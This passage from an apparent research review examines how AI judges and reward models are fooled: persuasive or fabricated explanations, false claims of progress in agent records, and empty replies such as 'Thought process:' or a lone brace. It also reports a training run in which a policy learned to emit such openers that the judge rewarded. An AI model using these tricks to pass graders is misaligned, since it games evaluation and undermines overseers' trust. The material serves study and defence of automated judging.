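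An earlier study had suggested that rhetoric was a particular danger. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, such as claims that an expert had validated the work or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. They left the derivations unchanged. The additions led all 14 judges to give higher scores to some of the wrong solutions.

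The increases were mostly small. Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. The added sentences lowered GPT-4o's average score in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set. Asking one judge to reason before scoring tended to increase its bias, because it included the persuasive sentences in its justification.

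In JUPE, however, Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing the explanation with information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The persuasive sentences that Hwang and colleagues added may have had only a modest extra effect because the solutions already contained a full derivation. Hwang and colleagues also tested only wrong solutions, so they could not rule out general leniency.

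### Separating the criterion from discrimination

Because JUPE includes correct answers, Cai and colleagues can distinguish a judge that has become more generous from one that has become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They do this with signal detection theory. Their formulas come from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), which presents them for psychology experiments in which people tell two kinds of stimulus apart.

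In the theory, each response gives the judge some amount of apparent support, represented as a position on a line. Correct responses lie further to the right on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the groups form bell curves of equal width. The judge sets a threshold on the line and accepts every response to the right of it.

Two numbers describe the judge. Its discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the groups apart. The judge's decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. If c is negative, the threshold is left of the midpoint and the judge leans toward accepting.

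We can calculate both from the rejection rates. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If R₋ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R₊ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(R₋) − z(R₊)

c = ½ [z(R₋) + z(R₊)]

Without explanations, JUPE's judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones on average. The threshold therefore lies 0.19 standard deviations below the centre of the wrong answers (z(42.4%) ≈ −0.19) and 0.73 below the centre of the correct ones (z(23.3%) ≈ −0.73). The distance between the two centres, d′, is 0.54. The threshold lies 0.46 below their midpoint, so c is −0.46.

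With chains of thought, the rejection rates are 28.6% and 11.7%, and the corresponding positions are −0.57 and −1.19, so d′ is about 0.63 and c is about −0.88. The threshold has moved far toward acceptance, while the distance between the curves has hardly changed. The same calculation for the other conditions gives this table.

| Condition in JUPE | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
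|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Explanation of another item | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

These values come from the average rates. Cai and colleagues instead calculated d′ and c for each judge and then averaged them, with similar results. With chains of thought, c fell by an average of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.56). d′ rose by an average of 0.09, but the interval ran from −0.10 to +0.31, so the data are consistent with either a slight loss of discriminability or a moderate gain. Measured in percentage points, discrimination fell from 19 to 17. The judges became more willing to accept answers, but there is no clear evidence that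 they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Overall accuracy showed almost none of this. It fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a practical reason to report the criterion separately. Two models can discriminate equally well but have very different criteria, and they then need different fixes.

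However, a lower criterion c does not necessarily mean that the judge has lowered its standard, because signal detection theory only measures where the threshold lies relative to the two curves. If an explanation made every answer look better supported by the same amount, both curves would move to the right and c would fall even though the judge's standard had not changed. Cai and colleagues describe the effect as a lower bar for acceptance, but the numbers are equally consistent with a judge that keeps its bar and treats any coherent explanation as extra support.

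Some of Tu and colleagues' results do not fit the pattern in JUPE. On Natural Questions, adding Qwen3-8B's chains barely changed GLM4-32B's d′ (from 1.53 to 1.41) but lowered the reasoning model GLM4-Z1-32B's d′ from 1.54 to 0.87. Adding DeepSeek-V3.1's chains lowered GPT-4o's d′ from 2.50 to 0.68, so GPT-4o lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

JUPE's judges may have avoided a drop in discriminability because they could check a short explanation against an image, while a judge of factual questions has only its own uncertain memory to compare with a long and detailed chain. Nobody has tested this directly. It may matter less that JUPE's judges had little discriminability to lose, because it did not fall on the everyday scenes either, where the average rates give a d′ of about 1.7 without explanations.

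### Asking the judge to reason first

Most of JUPE's judges did very little reasoning. The standard prompt asked for a single letter, and Cai and colleagues set each proprietary model to its lowest available reasoning level. This was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore had the highest reasoning setting, and it was one of the two judges that resisted explanations on the main set. This suggests that reasoning may help judges resist explanations, but it is only one model, and it may have resisted because it is more capable in other ways.

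A more direct test used six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one version, the models gave their rating immediately, and in the other, they first wrote out their reasoning step by step. The average ratings below are on a scale from 0 ("definitely incorrect") to 100 ("definitely correct").

| Judge's instructions | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with plain explanation | Correct answer alone | Correct answer with plain explanation |
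|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at once | 55.5 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Reason, then rate | 61.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

Having the judges reason before rating reduced the effect of a plain explanation on the ratings of wrong answers from 14.1 points to 11.5. But it also raised the ratings of answers without an explanation, so wrong answers with an explanation were rated higher than when the judges didn't reason first. The gap between correct and wrong answers was 12 to 14 points in every case. When the judges used a scale from 0 to 3, reasoning first again reduced the effect of all three kinds of explanation, by about 1 to 5 points.

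Reasoning made these six open models slightly harder to mislead with an explanation, but it did not make them less lenient in general. *Gaming the Judge* found a stronger effect in one judge, which became harder to mislead when given a larger thinking budget.

The format of the response made more difference than the judge's reasoning. Normally the prompt labels the answer and the explanation separately, and explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 14 points. When Cai and colleagues merged the two into one text that ended with the answer, as most real responses do, the increase was 20 to 23 points.

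### Warnings and instructions to solve first

Cai and colleagues also tried to fix the judges by adding one sentence to the prompt, and tested five such sentences on ten judges. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with persuasive explanations.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
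| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The paper describes the two best results as increases of 25% and 13% in the rejection of wrong answers. These are relative increases, equivalent to regaining 6.0 and 3.1 of the 15.8 percentage points that the judges had lost. Simply warning a judge about the explanation had almost no effect on average.

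Even the gain from the instruction to be cautious comes mostly from two judges. With it, Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, and Gemma 3-4B rejected 58.2%, up from 36.6%, but both also rejected about 15 points more of the correct answers. The other eight judges gained only 2 points on average. The average rates give a d′ of about 0.5 with or without the instruction, so it seems to have reversed part of the change in criterion without affecting how well the judges distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

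That is roughly what we should expect from an instruction to be careful, because it contains no information about the image. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models' decisions to comply with or refuse requests. Across 13 models, the type of system prompt affected the response criterion (partial η², a measure of effect size, of 0.29) much more than discriminability (0.08).

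The weak result for solving first is only limited evidence against the method. The added instruction was to determine their own answer, but the next was to output only a letter, so most judges had nowhere to write their answer down. They also saw the candidate answer and its explanation from the start. Writing down an answer before seeing the response can work better, because the response can no longer influence it.

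### When a shift toward acceptance is reasonable

An explanation is legitimate evidence about an answer, so a judge that changes its verdict after reading one has not necessarily made a mistake. Tu and colleagues point out that a correct derivation usually leads to a correct answer, but a flawed derivation can too. Comparing a judge's verdicts on a single answer with and without its explanation therefore cannot show whether the judge gave the explanation too much weight.

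GLM4-Z1-32B's large shift was partly reasonable. On GSM8K, it was "certain" about 43% of the correct answers when it saw them alone, and about 87% when it also saw the working. Its instructions were to say "certain" only if it was sure, so it makes sense that it said so less often without the working. But the number of wrong answers it accepted also rose when it saw the working, from 12 to 21 out of 30.

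We can excuse only some of this. If a judge's confidence matches how often it is right, reading derivations should make it more confident about some answers and less confident about others, without changing its average confidence. If the average rose, the judge could have predicted the increase and been more confident from the start. The share of answers it accepts may still rise, because a verdict depends only on whether confidence has passed a threshold.

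This justification does not apply to JUPE's judges. They accepted about two thirds of the answers when they saw no explanation and 79% when they saw chains of thought, although fewer than half were correct. The explanations therefore moved the acceptance rate further from the share of correct answers. The plain explanations in particular deserved little weight. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one on request for every answer, right or wrong, so having an explanation did not make an answer more likely to be correct. Only the explanation's content could help, and the judge could check it against the image.

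We also learn little from this design about how the explanation changed the verdict, because the judges in the main experiments of both studies replied with only a word or a letter. One way to learn more is to record whether a judge that rejects a faulty answer names the right fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this in its study of how records of an AI system's procedure affect the AI overseers that check its recommendations. When an overseer rejects a faulty recommendation, the researchers record whether it names the requirement that the recommendation violated. An overseer can reject 99% of the faulty recommendations and still be a poor judge if it also rejects 58% of the correct ones, as happened in one of their results.

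## Fabricated reasoning and empty reasoning phrases

When an explanation leads a judge to accept a wrong answer, the judge may have followed the argument or merely responded to the appearance of one. "The cut and the increase cancel" is a false argument about the coat, and a judge can go wrong by retracing it. A response that consists only of the words "Thought process:" contains no argument, so a judge that accepts it has either relied on the response's form or ignored the response altogether. Researchers study both failures with text they have made up or rewritten, which lets them control what it contains.

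### Short cues between two options

*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces THEATER, a benchmark that tests how models react to text that imitates reasoning. Seventeen models chose between two answers, once with a clean prompt and once with the imitation added. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o1 and GPT-5, and seven were ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The benchmark had eight data sets of 100 items each. Four contained pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labelled as preferable. The other four contained factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with one right and one wrong option.

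The simplest imitations of reasoning were short cues placed between the two options: "wait wait", "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought". Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and the robustness rate, which is the share of choices that stayed the same when a cue was added. The results below are averaged over data sets and cues.

| Data sets | Models | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Robustness rate |
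|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ordinary | 73.8% | 66.4% | 80.3% |
| Preference | Reasoning | 68.8% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Factual | Ordinary | 86.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Factual | Reasoning | 81.5% | 78.9% | 83.8% |

The paper reports a robustness gap of about 10 points between ordinary and reasoning models, but its results for the individual sets show gaps of 5.5 points on preferences and less than 4 on factual questions. The reasoning models changed their choices more often than the ordinary ones but lost slightly less accuracy.

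This is possible because the robustness rate counts both harmful changes, from the right option to the wrong one, and helpful changes, from wrong to right. With two options, the share of changed choices is the sum of the two, and the loss of accuracy is harmful changes minus helpful ones. On the preference sets, the ordinary models therefore made about 13.5 harmful and 6.2 helpful changes per 100 choices, and the reasoning models made about 15.2 and 10.1, so more than two thirds of the reasoning models' extra changes were helpful.

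Many of the changes may come from random sampling rather than the cues. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the study did not compare a model's answers across two runs of the same clean prompt. A reasoning model samples a long chain of thought before it chooses, so its answers could vary more even if it is no easier to mislead.

Another problem is that the wrong option always came second in the cue experiments, so a shift toward wrong answers can't be distinguished from a shift toward whatever follows the cue. Wang and colleagues suggest that models favour the second option because, in ordinary text, a conclusion often follows a phrase like "wait, let me think". If so, the same cue might have raised accuracy had the correct option come second.

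The cues were also outside both answers and contained no argument for either. They test how sensitive a model is to stray words in its prompt rather than whether a bad argument can persuade it.

### Fabricated chains in favour of the wrong option

THEATER's longer insertions do support the wrong option. Claude 3.5, which was not among the models tested, wrote three kinds: a single-sentence endorsement, such as a claim that most experts agree; a short argument in several steps; and a false reflection, written as if someone had reconsidered an initial impression and settled on the wrong answer. For the coat, the reflection might begin with $96 and end with the claim that the two percentages must cancel after all. Wang and colleagues placed the text after both options and varied which option came first.

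They give detailed results for two sets, Truthy-DPO (pairs of responses that differ in truthfulness) and chemistry. The clean figures below come from the cue experiments, which kept the options in a fixed order, so the comparison is approximate.

| Data set | Models | Clean | Endorsement | Argument | False reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy-DPO | Ordinary | 65% | 49% | 60% | 56% |
| Truthy-DPO | Reasoning | 63% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
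| Chemistry | Ordinary | 78% | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Chemistry | Reasoning | 76% | 55% | 59% | 58% |

On Truthy-DPO, the one-sentence endorsement did far more harm than the argument. In chemistry, all three did roughly the same harm, far more than any of the short cues. The ordinary models chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

An endorsement contains no reasoning steps, so a model swayed by one is deferring to a claim about what experts think rather than following a derivation. A longer argument may do less harm on some tasks because it contains steps the model can reject.

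The reasoning models held up better in chemistry, by 13 to 19 points. But a comparison of related models shows that almost all of this advantage comes from DeepSeek's models.

| Chemistry accuracy | Endorsement | Argument | False reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 37% | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 44% | 33% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 40% | 35% | 22% |
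| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 55% | 73% | 74% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 52% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-5 chat (ordinary) | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 58% | 63% | 64% |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the fabricated text well, and DeepSeek's four smaller reasoning models also did better on average than the ordinary models. But QwQ-32B did no better than Qwen2.5-32B, and o1 did worse than GPT-4o on all three kinds of text, so the ability to reason at length was not enough to protect these two models.

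All of these insertions imitate real judging imperfectly because they belong to neither response. A model might reasonably treat a sentence after both options as a hint from the person asking the question. Inside a response, the same sentence would clearly come from the party being evaluated.

### What the thinking traces contain

Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write before choosing. They conclude that short cues make a model express more confidence, and that a model treats a fabricated chain of reasoning as its own. Their published evidence is six excerpts, one for each kind of inserted text, each shown beside an excerpt produced without that text.

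The cue excerpts are not very convincing. In two of the three, the model still reaches the right answer. In one of these, a question about proteins, the model picks the correct statement under both prompts. The paper describes the answer as flipping to the wrong option, but the two options had changed places between the prompts. In the third excerpt, the model compares two replies to a question about the best nearby restaurant. It leans toward the second reply without the cue and chooses the first with it, although the cues supposedly favour the second.

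The excerpts with fabricated chains fit their interpretation better. In one, DeepSeek-R1 repeats the claim that many experts prefer the first restaurant reply and writes that it still needs to reason the matter through. It then finds an argument for that reply and concludes that the experts probably prefer it for the same reason. The model justified a verdict it had taken from the endorsement. In one chemistry excerpt, the model copies an inserted sentence word for word, and in another it adopts an inserted calculation. Both break off before the model chooses an option, so they show that inserted text entered the reasoning but not how it affected the verdict.

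### Warnings and self-reflection

THEATER includes two prompts meant to protect the models. One instructs the model to examine all the evidence, check that each step follows and avoid being influenced by elaborate but empty reasoning. The other instructs it to pause and consider whether superficial features are influencing it. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, across the three kinds of cue or fabricated chain.

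| Inserted text | Data set | Models | Warning | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | Chemistry | Ordinary | 0 to +8 | −2 to +1 |
| Cues | Chemistry | Reasoning | +4 to +9 | +4 to +10 |
| Cues | Truthy-DPO | Ordinary | 0 to +5 | −4 to +2 |
| Cues | Truthy-DPO | Reasoning | −5 to +1 | −8 to −1 |
| Fabricated chains | Chemistry | Ordinary | +5 to +9 | −1 to +4 |
| Fabricated chains | Chemistry | Reasoning | +4 to +6 | +2 to +5 |
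| Fabricated chains | Truthy-DPO | Ordinary | −12 to 0 | −3 to +1 |
| Fabricated chains | Truthy-DPO | Reasoning | +1 to +4 | −1 to +3 |

The 8-point loss that Wang and colleagues highlight as a sign that self-reflection can make reasoning models worse comes from one model, o1-mini. Its accuracy on those items fell from 99% to 20%, while the average of the other nine reasoning models did not change. The correct option always came first in the cue experiments, so o1-mini may simply have gone from nearly always picking the first option to usually picking the second.

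The gains in chemistry are also hard to interpret. With either prompt, the reasoning models reached 84–87% despite the cues, well above the 76% they scored on clean questions. A prompt that only removed the influence of a cue should bring accuracy back to 76%. The prompts may have also helped the models do chemistry, but the study did not test the prompts on clean questions.

Small differences in accuracy mean little because the paper's averages are inconsistent. For reasoning models that saw "Let me think" on Truthy-DPO, without either protective prompt, the paper reports an average accuracy of 56% in one table and 68% in another.

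The warning recovered only part of the loss caused by fabricated chains. With the warning, the ordinary models scored 46–52% in chemistry, compared with 78% on clean questions.

### False claims inside the response

*Gaming the Judge* avoids the main weakness of THEATER by putting the fabricated text where a judge would normally find it. Its judges read the record of an AI agent's attempt at a web task, including screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decide whether the agent succeeded. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning in 800 of these records, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the new text.

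Some rewrites changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more competent or more reflective. Others added false claims. In one record, the agent had to book from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The rewrite added a claim that the site had confirmed the correct date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success even though the record still contained the wrong click.

False claims of progress misled the judges most. They raised the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model, by 20 to 30 points. A confident style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a reflective style had the least effect. The reasoning models were at both extremes of the nine judges tested. GLM-4.1V accepted more than half of the failed attempts that came with false claims of progress, while o4-mini and GPT-5 mini were among the hardest to mislead. The study attributes their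 resistance to better use of the screenshots.

A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning helped more here than similar warnings did in JUPE. It cut the increase in false positives from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. This is probably because the warning directed the judge to better evidence, the actions and screenshots, which recorded what the agent had actually done. But when judges became more resistant, they often also rejected more successful attempts.

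Style can matter more when a judge has nothing to check a claim against. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models evaluate sources, using three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. The models gave weight to text that sounded methodologically careful, and impossible statistics made little difference. Thinking changed how much presentation affected the models, but it did not help any of them tell impossible statistics from valid ones. Evaluating a source is a different task from grading an answer, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

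### Judges that accept an empty response

When a judge accepts a response with a fabricated argument, some doubt remains about why. Empty responses remove that doubt because they contain no answer or argument, so accepting one is always an error.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this failure when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B compared each response with a reference answer and rewarded those it accepted. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, the trained model replied "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and nearly all its other replies were similar reasoning openers. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a separate training run in which a policy learned to submit empty symbols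 and gibberish.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six reasoning openers in four languages. They used five question sets, two with mixed subjects and three in mathematics. The judges saw the question and the reference answer. The researchers prompted general-purpose models to compare only the final answers, to say no if the response was unclear or incomplete, and to reply with a single word. The table shows the average false positive rates over the ten responses, with the worst result for any single response on any set in the last column.

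| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
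| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |

On the multi-subject set, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet rarely accepted empty responses, but they did so more often on other datasets. For example, o1 accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 10.8% of the NaturalReasoning questions and "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 37.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems. A judge that does well on one subject may therefore do badly on another, and reasoning before replying did not fully protect o1.

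General leniency cannot explain these results, because Qwen2.5-72B could tell right answers from wrong ones in ordinary responses. When five of the researchers graded 500 such responses by hand, its verdicts agreed closely with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Yet the same judge accepted empty responses, which contained no answer to examine, two thirds of the time on average.

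JUPE's judges avoided this failure and were slightly more likely to reject an answer when its explanation was empty. The difference is that JUPE paired the empty text with an actual answer, which the judges could still assess.

### How an empty response can pass

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false positive rates. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rates were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But the smallest model was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with those of human graders.

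Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large models may solve the question themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. The researchers sometimes saw Claude 4 do this. Such a judge would correctly work out that the coat costs $96, see that the reference answer is also $96, and reply yes to a response that reads only "Thought process:".

If this explanation is right, removing the question from the prompt should help, because the judge can no longer solve it. Doing so lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0 on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question in mathematics but warn that judges often need it in other subjects, where two answers may be equivalent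 only in the context of the question.

The same explanation suggests that asking a judge to reason first could backfire, because it gives the judge a chance to solve the problem. In another test, four judges reasoned step by step, and a majority vote over five attempts decided each verdict. The table compares the false positive rates with the one-word prompt and with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
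|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% → 34.6% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% → 5.3% | 62.3% → 34.5% | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% → 30.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% → 43.4% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

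Reasoning and voting lowered the rate in 12 of the 20 cases and raised it in 8. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, where it went from rejecting most empty responses to accepting nearly all of them. A small model has the most to gain from writing out a solution on these problems, so the increase fits the idea that the judge compares its own answer with the reference. The model's rate hardly changed on AIME's much harder problems, which a small model would rarely solve.

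The researchers introduced reasoning and voting at the same time, so the test cannot separate their effects. Voting probably had less effect, because it mainly removes random errors. If a judge makes the same mistake on most attempts, the majority vote will also be wrong.

### Training judges to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues also trained more resistant judges, which they call Master Reward Models. They started with 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project and added 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o mini, each cut off after the first sentence. That sentence typically only described what the solution would do. They labelled all the truncated solutions as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data.

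The smaller judge accepted 0.1% of empty responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any set. Its training data contained none of the ten test responses. It did not become noticeably stricter with real answers, and its agreement with the human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of this improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. An earlier model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B on the 160,000 responses alone, had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated solutions helped most where that model was still weak, accepting some empty responses up to 11.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, which labeled the 160,000 responses, is easily fooled by empty text, but the smaller model trained on its labels learned to reject such text.

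However, the new judges were tested on a fixed list of responses, not against a policy searching for their weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors by judges and other automatic checkers, and note that nobody had tested this defence during a training run. They also describe a judge that other researchers trained to reject phrases known to fool it. This judge prevented collapses in training, but a new search found phrases that judges trained this way accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Training on known examples may therefore fix only part of the weakness.

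### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) retested the flaw on open judges, including two Qwen models released in 2026. For each of 471 mathematics problems, the judge compared an empty or meaningless response with the reference answer.

Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:", the best-known reasoning opener, on 3.2% of the problems and Qwen3.8-27B on 1.5%, compared with 86% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen3.6-35B also accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, a rate comparable to those that Zhao and colleagues found in their weakest judges. Qwen3.8-27B rejected the brace every time. Both newer judges ran with thinking switched off, so the results do not show whether reasoning would prevent these errors. Lyu and colleagues tested no proprietary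 judges.

Their results also cast doubt on whether removing the question from the prompt is a general defence. The prompt for these judges already left out the question, and Qwen2.5-7B still accepted the opener on 86% of the problems. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, which also left out the question, the same model had accepted the opener on only 12.1% of the MATH problems. The exact wording of the instructions, or the form of the verdict, seems to matter a great deal.

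Accuracy on ordinary responses also does not predict resistance to empty reasoning phrases. Lyu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a version fine-tuned as a judge. The fine-tuned judge graded ordinary responses more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of the problems, compared with 37% for the original.

Empty responses are easy to detect without a judge. Lyu and colleagues wrote simple rules to identify responses with no final answer and no real mathematical work. The rules correctly classified all 6,123 responses in a collection of known tricks and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. Such rules would not catch the false argument about the coat, because it includes working and ends with a definite price.

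## Whether the judge shares an error or takes it from the response

A judge that accepts $100 for the coat may have followed the response's argument, or it may share the misconception behind it.

Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by having many models judge one another's answers. If shared errors are the cause, judges should be most lenient toward their own answers and those of closely related models. Researchers can separate them more directly by having the judge solve the problem itself and then comparing its answer with its verdict.

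### Judges and their own mistakes

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models from seven families solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's answers without a reference. The judges reasoned before each verdict. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more wrong answers it accepted from itself and from other models in its family. But better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from models in other families.

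Lu and colleagues also found that when the solver and judge were different models, the judge accepted more wrong answers the more the solver's solutions resembled its own. They measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the two models' lists. The pattern held both within and across model families.

Training models to reason strengthened the pattern. The trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models accepted more of their own wrong answers than their base versions did, but they became more useful for judging answers from other model families.

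A judge can make the same error as a response without being persuaded by it. A model that judges its own wrong answers sees only questions it has already got wrong, so it will probably get many of them wrong again. This selection is stricter for reasoning models, because they often check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors are those the checks missed, and another check by the same model may well miss them too.

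Jin and colleagues controlled for more of the alternative explanations in their study of medical images. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given on five question sets, without knowing which model wrote it. The analysis of these 122,364 judgments adjusted for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge would accept another model's error 50% of the time, it would accept a comparable error of its own about 70% of the time at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

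Jin and colleagues do not claim to know whether the cause is a shared blind spot, a familiar style or some other trait of the model. The judges also favoured their own correct answers, so part of the effect is a general preference for the model's own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but only three of the six judges clearly showed this difference.

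### One judge, one problem, two wrong solutions

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions. To compare the writers fairly, they measured how often judges accepted wrong solutions only on problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Two judges that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, also accepted wrong solutions more often when the writer was stronger.

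Wrong solutions from stronger models contained fewer obvious faults, such as contradictions, arithmetic errors or a missing final answer. Judges that look for such faults will therefore find less to object to in these solutions.

Judges also tend to write their own solutions for comparison, which can lead to the opposite error of rejecting a correct response. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, its own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases.

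One pair of verdicts shows that a judge can solve a problem and still follow a wrong derivation. The problem is to find the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, choose numbers with an even sum. The sum is even if both choose an odd prime, which has probability 25/36, or if both choose 2, which has probability 1/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

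Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then contradicted itself and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2 and answered 25/36. The same judge wrote that both numbers must be odd, confirmed the remaining steps and accepted the answer.

The judge does not seem to have held GPT-4o's misconception beforehand, so it probably took the error from the response. But this is one hand-picked example, and Llama's correct list of cases may have helped the judge reach 13/18.

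Having models judge one another cannot show how often a judge takes an error from the response rather than sharing it, because changing the model that writes the response changes the answer, derivation and style at once. When a judge accepts a related model's error, it may be following reasoning that looks familiar, or it may reach the same conclusion independently.

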